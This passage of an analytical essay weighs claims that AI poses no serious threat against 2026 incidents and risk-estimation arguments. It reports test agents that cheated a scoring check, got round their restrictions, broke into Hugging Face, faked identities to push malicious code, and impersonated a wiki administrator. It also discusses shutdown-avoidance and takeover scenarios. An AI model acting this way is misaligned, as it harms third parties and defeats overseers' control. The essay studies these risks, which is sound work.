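In the same post, Tayyar Madabushi repeated that LLMs pose no existential threat and added that there was no evidence that any such threat was imminent. He wrote that a completely different technology might pose one someday, but that there was no sign this was likely or even possible. He wanted policymakers to focus on present dangers such as fake news.

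His later paper with Bonial and Torgbi makes a more careful claim. They reject the view that LLMs only parrot their training data, since a model given a single definition of an invented phrase, "winking at pringles", can interpret new uses of it. But they also reject the view that LLMs reason as people do, because LLMs often fail when a familiar problem is changed slightly. They propose that a prompt directs the model to relevant patterns in its training data, from which it extrapolates. They say it would count against this proposal if a model could still apply its knowledge to new problems in a test that ruled out help from those patterns.

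Bonial and colleagues limit this account to LLMs that only handle text, and explicitly exclude agents and models with tools. They argue that an LLM without tools never does anything except answer its user, and they may be right. Limiting the claim this way makes it easier to defend, but it also removes most of the reassurance people took from the 2024 headline, because those who worry about loss of control are mostly worried about the excluded systems.

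An older version of the limit was about goals. In 2016, a panel of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone and colleagues) that it had found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. The panel added that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", and that nobody was likely to in the near future. This claim covered only the state of the field and the next few years, so it was much weaker than Samuel's view that no machine could have a will. The panel's forecast was right about the systems of the following years. By 2026, researchers could use agents to test both this limit and the one from Bath.

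### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that agents can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and run each model on the same set. They then fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, and a 50% success rate would be poor for an employee.

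METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates a horizon of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late that year. These estimates are imprecise. METR's original estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the estimates for recent models by up to a fifth. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because it considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring longer horizons. The estimates support the claim that horizons grew several times over in about a year, but not a precise ranking of the newest models.

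That growth is evidence against the idea that LLMs need detailed guidance for anything complicated. An agent that finishes a five-hour task has made a long series of choices that nobody specified. But people choose METR's tasks and define success in advance, so a long time horizon doesn't show whether an agent would stay within its task. Two sets of tests in July 2026 provided evidence about that, although neither was designed to.

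### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The fullest accounts are METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). For METR's report, two of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning.

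The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the most the models could do. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

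The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw. This was impossible for many of them, since 30 to 40% of the programs in the test cannot be broken that way, according to an estimate quoted by METR. OpenAI also intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions.

Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a message where other agents could find it, asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Much of this traffic was about cheating. The agents had quickly worked out how to calculate the hidden string without breaking into anything. But some had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that a scoring program would also check how they had obtained the string. They spent days looking for ways to fool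 this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

The agents divided up the work without a human manager. The one that had started the message board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and some of the agents that received them passed parts on to others. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that came from the new agent. Other agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group.

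The attack began as part of this effort. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials and shared them. The next day the agents gained access to data on the company's servers, and hundreds stopped their other work to join in. About 700 took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, they took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. METR concluded that their main motive was to find out how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI put more weight on attempts to look up solutions. Both agree that the agents were trying to pass the test and that nobody had told them to attack anyone.

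The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent noted that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline.

Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process had ended their runs. No leading coordinator of the attack remained active. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day, but some continued inside OpenAI's research systems until 19 July, when the company's security monitoring raised an alert.

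Some details are uncertain because METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material, which was far too much for three people to read. That model made many mistakes, often adopted the agents' point of view, and had itself taken part in the attack. METR's investigators warn that it may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. The main events are more certain, because the messages survive and Hugging Face had reported the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own tests.

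### Britain's 122 test runs

Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in its own tests had tried to deceive real people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. The agents did not need to escape to reach the outside world, because AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools. AISI had also disabled the developers' filters and had not told the agents to leave real people alone.

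AISI found nothing outside the limits of the test in 112 of the runs. In the other ten, it counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by one agent, so they are not 19 independent cases.

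In that effort, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files to real people and tried to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. But AISI judged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on a person being alert.

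AISI's test setup contributed to this. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended limits. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake cannot be the whole explanation. AISI does not know to what extent the agent believed the people it was writing to were part of a simulation, or how often agents would behave like this outside a test.

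### How independent the agents were

The July attack was unexpected, innovative and dangerous, the kind of act Tayyar Madabushi had said in 2024 that people need not fear. That claim is false if it covers agents built on LLMs, and a headline about "AI" certainly covered them. Neither incident involved a text-only model, so neither contradicts the later paper's narrower claim about such models.

People had given every agent its task, so a defender could reply that the agents were still following instructions. But those instructions did not keep the agents under control. OpenAI had told its agents which method to use, and they worked hard to get around that rule. Once they reached the message board, they also received requests and assignments from other agents, which METR notes they may have treated as instructions. Needing instructions makes a system safer only if the instructions come from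 the people responsible for it.

The claim that LLMs cannot learn on their own is correct in the sense that using a model does not change its parameters. In practice, agents made up for this by writing things down, so what one agent discovered could outlast its run. The coordinator at OpenAI took over its predecessor's notes and did not have to repeat the work. In AISI's tests, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

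Training changes a model, sometimes in ways that nobody intended. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to its research model, it found that unauthorised messages between agents and elaborate cheating had both become more common as training went on. OpenAI believes that the messages grew out of exercises in which it had allowed agents to cooperate, and it found that training had rewarded some of the cheating. These findings also cast doubt on Gurevych's more cautious statement, which warned that AI might still be a threat but said that "we can control the learning process of LLMs very well".

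The 2016 panel's limit has held up better. The agents' goals came from their tasks and mostly stayed tied to them. The coordinator with the large budget joined the attack partly because it hoped Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, though its record ends soon afterwards. Some agents did drift from their tasks. One wrote that its task had originally been a hacking challenge but that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary", and OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were gathering access and information for the group. But the group's main project was still to pass the test. There is no evidence from either incident that an agent had a goal that would outlast the task it came from.

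The agents were not self-sustaining either. They ran for days at most, on computers that OpenAI and AISI paid for, and the attack on Hugging Face faded once most of the runs had ended. These tests did not address whether agents could survive for long outside a laboratory, paying for their own computing and avoiding people who wanted to stop them.

The agents also could not work reliably without help. Many of those at OpenAI already had the correct string and could have scored full marks by submitting it. They got in one another's way and sometimes crashed their own runs, and OpenAI found that the whole effort had not improved their scores. METR also used the model that had helped attack Hugging Face as an analyst, but could not trust it to summarise the records of the attack without leaving out data or inventing differences.

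However, unreliability limits AI less in a break-in than in ordinary work such as accounting, because a break-in may need only one success. In the July attack, one agent's success let hundreds of others in. METR thinks the filters OpenAI had switched off would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. If so, the public is safer because of the filters, not because the models can't act without being told, and that safety depends on developers keeping the filters on and effective.

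## Does serious harm require understanding, intention or a will?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to pass a test, and nobody has shown that they understood or wanted anything in the way a person does. Many critics of the warnings about AI regard such episodes as engineering failures and say the danger people fear is different because it would require a mind. These critics are defending the necessity premise, which holds that serious harm requires understanding, an intention or a will. If the premise is true and no program has any of these, then better planning or hacking makes AI a better tool but not a threat in itself.

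### The case for a mind

Walid Saba, a researcher at Northeastern University, gave the most explicit version of this argument in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, on the blog of the computer science magazine *Communications of the ACM*. He was writing about GPT-4, which he admired, and he thought LLMs had overturned many old opinions about what machines could never do. He set misuse aside, because people can do harm with a rock or a knife, and considered only danger that comes from a machine's own intelligence.

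Saba argued that to cause harm in this sense, an entity must have a goal and a plan made up of subgoals. Before it moves on to the second subgoal, it has to know that it has achieved the first, which requires telling what is true now that was not true before. In his view, LLMs cannot tell what is true because they only multiply and add numbers, so they cannot carry out a harmful plan. He concluded that they "can never be harmful" on their own, although people may harm themselves by trusting what they write.

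A well-known thought experiment supports the idea that a program cannot know anything. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese characters, which he cannot read. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he gives answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding the questions or the answers. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand either, since it too only follows rules about symbols. Critics objected that the man in the room is only one part of the system and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not know what the characters meant.

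Emily Bender and Alexander Koller use a thought experiment to make a related argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages without ever seeing an island, then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the people. It manages small talk well. But when a bear attacks the other person and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never learned what "bear" and "stick" refer to.

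Searle applied his view to AI risk in 2014, in a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for *The New York Review of Books*. He granted that only behaviour matters when a computer flies a plane or plays chess. But he argued that the fear of a malicious machine makes sense only if its malice is real, and that malice cannot be real without consciousness. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar point about motives. He thinks doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, a Chinese news report on an open letter he published in September 2026. In the same letter Pinker took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, so he applies the premise that harm requires such a motive only to a takeover.

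### Whether a test could detect understanding

Searle stipulated that the answers from his Chinese room are as good as a native speaker's, so no exam or benchmark could refute his claim that the room lacks understanding. But this also means the claim offers no reassurance about safety. If the missing understanding never affects what a system does, it will not stop the system from doing harm. If the slips of paper leaving the room were commands for a computer, and the rulebook were good enough to produce a break-in, the victim would lose the data even though the man inside had no idea what he was doing.

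Bender and Koller's argument is easier to test, because it predicts a failure that anyone can look for. When they put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it wrote nonsense. Today's chatbots give sensible advice. Bender and Koller could still be right about meaning, since the internet is full of advice about bears, and developers now train models on images and human feedback as well as text. But the person facing the bear gets usable help whether or not the chatbot understands the question, and someone planning an attack might too.

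"Understanding" can also mean having an internal model of a situation that guides what one does, and researchers can look for such a model inside a network. For *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They could read the positions of the discs from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the network chose moves that suited the altered position. The result shows that a network can learn a model of something from symbols alone, but Othello is too small and self-contained to show how well an LLM models a hospital or a war.

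Saba's argument depends on using "know" in two of these senses. An agent that tries a stolen password gets back either an error or a list of files, and chooses its next step accordingly. If that counts as knowing whether it has reached a subgoal, agents can do this and the last step of his argument is false. If knowing requires a conscious mental state, agents may well lack it, but a plan does not depend on having one, just as a thermostat does not need beliefs to turn off the heating at the right temperature.

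He could fairly reply that agents often misjudge their own progress, as many of those at OpenAI did. But researchers can measure this unreliability and developers can reduce it, so it gives no reason to think that a machine could never carry out a harmful plan.

### The reply from competence

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the best-known reply in *Human Compatible* (2019). Suppose an expert analyses a program and predicts that it will form and carry out a plan that destroys humanity, much as a chess program plans to beat its opponent. Learning that the program is conscious would not change the prediction, so Russell concluded that competence is what matters.

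Russell had a separate argument for why a machine would do something dangerous, which competence alone does not explain. A robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off. If it can work this out, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Because a person supplies the robot's goal, the example also answers a writer in Persuasion, an online magazine, who calls it preposterous that AI systems will "grow their own goals" and decide to exterminate people.

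Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause extinction, relies on the same idea. In *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, he said that an AI far more capable than people would not need to hate them to eliminate them, because competing for the same resources would be enough. He thinks that training on vast numbers of hard problems teaches a system whatever habits help to solve them, including cheating and gathering resources. OpenAI's finding that training had rewarded some of its agents' cheating supports the part about cheating. There is much less evidence that training produces a general tendency to gather resources, as opposed to a tendency to do whatever helps with the current task.

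The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects to this line of reply. The essayist accuses AI's most alarmed critics of retreating, because they used to predict that AI would develop malign intentions and now insist that it does not matter whether it has any. Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, treat whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win as a question about how to define the word. The essayist answers that wanting matters "predictively", meaning that a machine that really wants things will behave differently from one that does not.

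This is a better objection than Searle's because it implies a difference that people could observe. Stockfish suggests what that difference might be. It will sacrifice its queen to win, but it will not try to stop someone from ending the game by unplugging the computer, whereas a person desperate to win might. Russell's argument therefore requires a system that is not only competent at its task but also treats everything affecting its goal, including the people in charge, as something to manage.

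A system's behaviour will show whether it does this, so researchers can study the question without first settling whether the system is conscious. On this measure, the agents in the July attack fell somewhere between Stockfish and the coffee robot. They went far outside their test by treating another company's servers as a way to pass it. But some also gave up their own chances of success to help the group, which the coffee robot would have no reason to do.

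### The "not going rogue" essays

After the incidents of summer 2026, several writers objected to the word "rogue". A Los Angeles Times columnist argued in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that handlers still controlled the agents, but had encouraged the behaviour and stopped paying attention. He quoted Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, who blames the people who failed to make the tests safe and thinks talk of scheming swarms continues a long tradition of misleading metaphors.

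Mitchell is right about the blame, but assigning it, like Samuel's reply to Wiener, does not make another attack less likely. The columnist also claims that the agents remained under control, but by his own account managers left some systems to run unattended. If people could control a system but don't notice that they need to, they have lost control of it until they notice.

Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, make a more philosophical version of the argument in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026). They argue that people who fear rogue AI contradict themselves by imagining a machine that has general intelligence but carries out an order literally even when the result is absurd. A truly general intelligence, they say, would notice the absurdity and ask what the order was for. They call LLMs "plot extenders" because, in their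 view, LLMs continue whatever story their context has started but cannot question it. On this view, an agent that breaks into a company is showing the limits of its intelligence, and giving it a body or tools would not by itself remove those limits.

There is no contradiction, because an agent can notice something without caring about it. A con artist understands what the victim wants and does something else. The agents in the July attack often wrote that what they were doing was outside their task, and many continued anyway. Archer and Suhendra could answer that writing such a sentence is not the same as taking responsibility for a plan, and they may be right. But that limit would make AI more dangerous, because an agent that can break into a company but can't question whether it should is worse to have on a network than one that can do neither. They accept that AI poses real risks, so their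 argument is mainly about what kind of failure people should prepare for.

People can dislike the word "rogue" and still be very concerned about what AI agents do. In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), the technology writer Glyn Moody calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism but treats the incidents as serious. One of his examples is a neglected German-language wiki that OpenAI agents took over and used as a message board. In May they began making some edits under an administrator's name, and they created a matching account name by replacing a Latin "e" with a nearly identical Cyrillic letter. Someone glancing at the wiki would have been fooled whether or not a program can really intend to deceive.

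### Which harms need which abilities

In the table below, planning means working out a course of several steps, and autonomy means taking many steps without a person's approval. Understanding, in its testable sense, means having a good enough internal model of the situation. A will means having a goal that does not come from any task a person set. The entries are judgments about what the AI system itself must have, and some are open to dispute.

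| Harm | Planning | Autonomy | Understanding | A will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person uses AI for a cyberattack | Helps, but the person can plan | Helps with scale | Some, of software | No |
| Persuasion and fraud | No | No | Very little | No |
| Accident with a system that works badly | No | No, but it can delay discovery | No; a lack of it is often the cause | No |
| Loss of control | Usually, though speed can be enough | Yes | Usually, of computers and overseers | No |
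| Extinction through deliberate misuse | Helps | No | Yes, of biology or weapons | No; a person supplies it |
| Extinction through an AI takeover | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

Harm through persuasion requires the least understanding. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by picking out words and turning the user's statements back into questions. The Los Angeles Times columnist recalls that people who knew it was a machine still thought it showed human emotions. A program that understands its audience will persuade better, but much of its success will still come from the victim's readiness to see a mind in it.

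Critics who call AI incompetent are giving a reason to worry about accidents, which often happen because a system lacks an ability it needs. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that many AI products do not work, and that debates about AI ethics tend to overlook this possibility. Some products attempt tasks that no system could do, such as reading criminality from a face. Others have design faults, break down when conditions change, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised. A system that wrongly labels people as fraudsters can ruin them without having a plan or understanding what fraud is.

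The Los Angeles Times columnist writes that the US military relied on AI to pick a target at the start of the Iran war, and that the target was a primary school where as many as 180 people died. The cause is uncertain, and his only evidence for the role of AI is a commander's general remark that AI tools speed up such work while people make the final decisions. If his account is right, software without a will can contribute to serious harm when people trust its errors.

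Misuse can be catastrophic too. In *How would AI kill all humans?*, a commentary on the Singaporean news site CNA, a professor describes how researchers at Stanford University used a language model for genetics to design 16 new viruses. The model did this without having any opinion about people. A mail-order laboratory made the viruses, and the experiment cost at most a couple of hundred thousand dollars. The writer in Persuasion argues that the same technology could produce vaccines, even a universal one, and that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. The technology could be used both to make vaccines and to cause harm, but Business Today, an Indian magazine, points out that a defender may have to guard against many possible attacks while an attacker needs only one that works.

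Loss of control does need autonomy, and usually planning, so the limits discussed in earlier sections mattered while they held. It does not need a will, as the July attack showed on a small scale. The only dispute about a will is in the bottom row. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, includes an aim to cause extinction among the things an AI would need to wipe out humanity. Soares and Russell would leave it out, since people might die as a side effect of some other aim. But Vermeer has a practical reason to include it, because killing everyone would take sustained effort long after most people had died or stopped mattering to the machine's other aims.

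### Why ability is not enough

A system could have every ability in the bottom row and still not cause extinction. Gary Marcus makes this point in his reply to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

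Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, does not believe that machines are trying to take over or that they are superintelligent yet, though he presumes they eventually will be. He grants both for the sake of argument and ignores the possibility of unplugging the machines. He argues that someone still has to explain how a motive and superintelligence would lead to the death of every human, and says he has never seen anyone do so with any sophistication. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best attempt, but finds the part about extinction weak. He also thinks that people who predict extinction underrate humanity and know nothing about how war works.

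Unlike dismissals based on a capability limit, this argument would still apply to a machine that could do everything. Marcus still takes smaller disasters seriously. In October 2026 he told Fox Business that AI will lead to human deaths and that letting companies police themselves is not enough, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

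Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, has argued that AI may already have something like general intelligence. Yet he told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that extinction by AI is "a made-up risk" about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow. The comparison is poor because companies are spending billions of dollars to develop AI, and no similar effort is under way to bring aliens here.

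Others have tried to identify the obstacles a machine would face. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer argues that simple arithmetic shows how hard extinction would be, since a disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 alive. He and his colleagues at RAND studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. According to the Los Angeles Times column, they could not rule out extinction but found that anyone attempting it would face significant constraints.

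Kaveh (2026), a physicist, objects in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs to the killing. He thinks their writers treat the physical world as something to hack and overlook how long it would take to move enough material to build a machine civilisation, and how hard it would be to hide preparations for a worldwide attack. Pinker adds that any intelligent system is limited by knowledge it can get only through observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that each generation of models is plainly more intelligent than the last and that one will eventually surpass people. That may well be true, but it doesn't establish how fast a more intelligent system could run experiments or build things.

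Defenders of the warnings often reply that nobody needs to know how an AI would defeat people to expect that it could, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without foreseeing a single move. Kaveh answers that the physical world is not a chessboard. The analogy does overlook differences in starting strength, because chess players begin with equal armies. A grandmaster who gives up a queen will still beat most beginners, but one who starts with only a king and a pawn will not. The outcome of a conflict with AI would similarly depend on how much physical power the AI had at the start.

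The scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, takes this into account. Governments give a superintelligent system factories and robots because they want economic growth and military strength. By 2030 it has built so much that people are in its way, and it kills them with a biological weapon. The professor writing for CNA says that the older story of a machine that turns the planet into paperclips "confuses intelligence with power", because courts, planners and protesters would block the factories. That objection is weaker against *AI 2027*, where the authorities want the factories. Kaveh's objection to the speed of construction still applies, and it makes 2030 very hard to believe. It is weaker for later dates, because slow construction only delays the outcome.

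The best reply to Marcus is that people could survive and still suffer a disaster they could never undo. In Exame's *Superinteligência fora de controle pode ser mais perigosa que arma nuclear* (2026), Soares mentions suggestions that AI systems might keep some people in a kind of zoo, or breed them as people bred dogs. He thinks these outcomes unlikely but says they would not change his conclusion. If 800,000 people survived and could never regain control of their future, that would still be an existential catastrophe. An AI system could cause it without hunting down the last survivors, so Marcus's challenge about complete annihilation mostly doesn't apply. Soares and his allies still have to explain how the system would take control and keep it, but that explanation needs fewer steps than one that ends in extinction.

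Critics also accuse the worriers of making claims that no evidence could refute. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this charge in its title, and Vermeer calls predictions of extinction "prophecies". No evidence could refute Searle's claim about understanding either, so a fair critic should object to both. Parts of the worriers' case can be tested, such as whether training teaches systems to cheat and whether agents resist being switched off. The prediction of extinction cannot be tested safely, because in Soares's view the first successful attempt would leave nobody to learn from it. This is a good reason to distrust any precise probability, including both Hubinger's 10% and the "zero chance" that Exame attributes to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

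Soares himself relies on a capability limit when he talks about the present. He told Exame that today's AI systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. Marcus would agree, but they differ over whether the obstacles to destroying humanity would stop a superintelligent machine, and over how soon anyone will build one.

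## How much should past refuted limits weaken a new dismissal?

Soares and Marcus both base their case for AI's safety today on capability limits. Careful researchers had documented the limits on planning, yet those limits lasted only a few years. The next limit a critic cites may not last either, but AI could overcome it without anything terrible happening. To judge how much the past failures matter, we have to estimate the chance that AI will overcome the new limit separately from the chance of harm if it does.

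### When a safety argument may be wrong

The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, raised a similar question about how far to trust a reassuring argument. Some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, and physicists replied that the risk was negligible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a risk calculation gives the right figure only if the argument behind it is sound. The full risk also includes the possibility that the argument has a flaw:

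P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(harm | sound) is the probability of harm given that the argument is sound.

In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. Together these give a risk of one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, it would be far more likely that the argument was flawed than that a one-in-a-billion event had occurred.

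A one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument is flawed is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, but their arguments can be long. One safety analysis for an earlier accelerator, at Brookhaven in New York State, took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the whole analysis would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one.

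Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the case for Brookhaven's safety after the accelerator had been running for five years. Physicists had been reassured by the Earth's survival through billions of years of natural collisions. But even if such collisions often destroyed planets, anyone alive to look would be on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The flawed argument had reached the right conclusion, which can also happen with arguments about AI.

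Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in an argument's background theory, in its model of the particular case, and in its arithmetic. Their example of a bad model is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. Its designers understood the physics but left out reactions involving one form of lithium, which supplied most of the explosion's energy. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Critics who relied on the planning limit in mid-2024 made a similar mistake if they thought it would protect anyone for long. The tests accurately measured the models of the day, but the argument didn't account for what extra training in reasoning could add.

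Doubt about an argument can raise or lower a risk estimate, but it mostly raises an estimate of one in a billion, which can hardly go lower. For the same reason, it mostly lowers the estimate of someone who is nearly certain of disaster. Suppose a person is 99% sure that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, but admits a 10% chance that the argument for this is wrong, in which case they would put the risk at 20%. Their estimate falls to about 91%. People who worry about AI rarely make this correction in public, although it applies to them too.

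A second, independent argument for safety helps because both would have to fail. Physicists gave three reasons why black holes from the collider would be harmless, each meant to hold even if the one before it was wrong. Two limits on AI would protect people in this way only if a single advance were unlikely to remove both. The claims that LLMs cannot plan and that they cannot do multi-step mathematics are nearly the same argument, since training in reasoning improved both abilities.

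### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose everyone agrees that AI systems lack some ability today, and a critic concludes that a certain catastrophe is very unlikely in the next ten years. If the argument is sound, the critic puts the risk at 1 in 10,000. (If its premises were exactly true the risk would be zero, so this small figure allows for their being slightly off.) If the argument is unsound, the risk is 2%. The critic is 90% sure that the limit will last and 90% sure that the harm requires the missing ability. If those two judgments are independent, the argument has an 81% chance of being sound, and the total risk is

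0.81 × 0.0001 + 0.19 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0039, or about 0.39%.

Now suppose the critic reads about past limits that fell and becomes only 50% sure that this one will last. The chance that the argument is sound drops to 45%, and the total risk becomes

0.45 × 0.0001 + 0.55 × 0.02 ≈ 0.011, or about 1.1%.

Taking past refuted limits into account nearly tripled the critic's estimate of the risk. The critic's earlier admission that the argument might be wrong had a larger proportional effect, multiplying the estimate by 39. Even if the critic became certain that AI would overcome the limit, the estimate could not exceed 2%, which is the risk the critic assigned if the argument fails.

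If that 2% were 1 in 10,000 instead, the total risk would be 1 in 10,000 both before and after the critic read the history. A critic who thinks AI would be just as safe without the limit has no reason to worry more when the limit seems less likely to last. Past failures are evidence about whether a limit will last, but they don't show how dangerous AI would be without it.

People disagree enormously about that risk. Freitas Groff (2023) tried to estimate it from reference classes, which are sets of similar past events used to judge how likely a new one is. The starting estimate for human extinction caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the choice of classes and the method of combining them. These estimates were not conditional on AI overcoming any particular limit, but putting the two extremes into the example shows how much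 its result depends on the estimate used.

| Risk if the argument is unsound | Total risk if the critic is 90% sure the limit will last | Total risk if the critic is 50% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 0.39% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 6 | 3.2% | 9.2% |

The total changes by at most a factor of three across a row, but by a factor of several hundred down a column. Two people could therefore agree completely about the history of refuted limits and still disagree widely about the danger.

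### Where the risk figure could come from

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of AI doom forecasts, argue that no reference class can be used to estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers, but there are no similar cases from which to estimate these probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, which they republished in October 2026, they consider animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, and argue that none of them is a basis for an estimate.

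They are right that the 2% in the example has no solid basis, but the 1 in 10,000 has none either. Someone who says that a refuted limit would make no difference to safety is also making an estimate, even without writing down a number, and should give a reason for it.

AI systems have already overcome some supposed limits, which provides a little evidence about the danger. They learned to plan and no catastrophe followed, so planning alone may not be enough to cause one. The evidence is weak because a catastrophe might need several abilities at once or more time. It is even weaker for extinction because, as Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out, nobody would be left to record an extinction. The absence of smaller disasters is better evidence, since people would survive to count them.

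In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) notes that the usual way to check a forecaster is to set a deadline and wait, which works poorly for a prediction that everyone will die. But people can observe smaller losses, he says, and may learn something from them about larger ones. Ord and colleagues recommended a similar check for any risk estimate that also predicts smaller and more common disasters.

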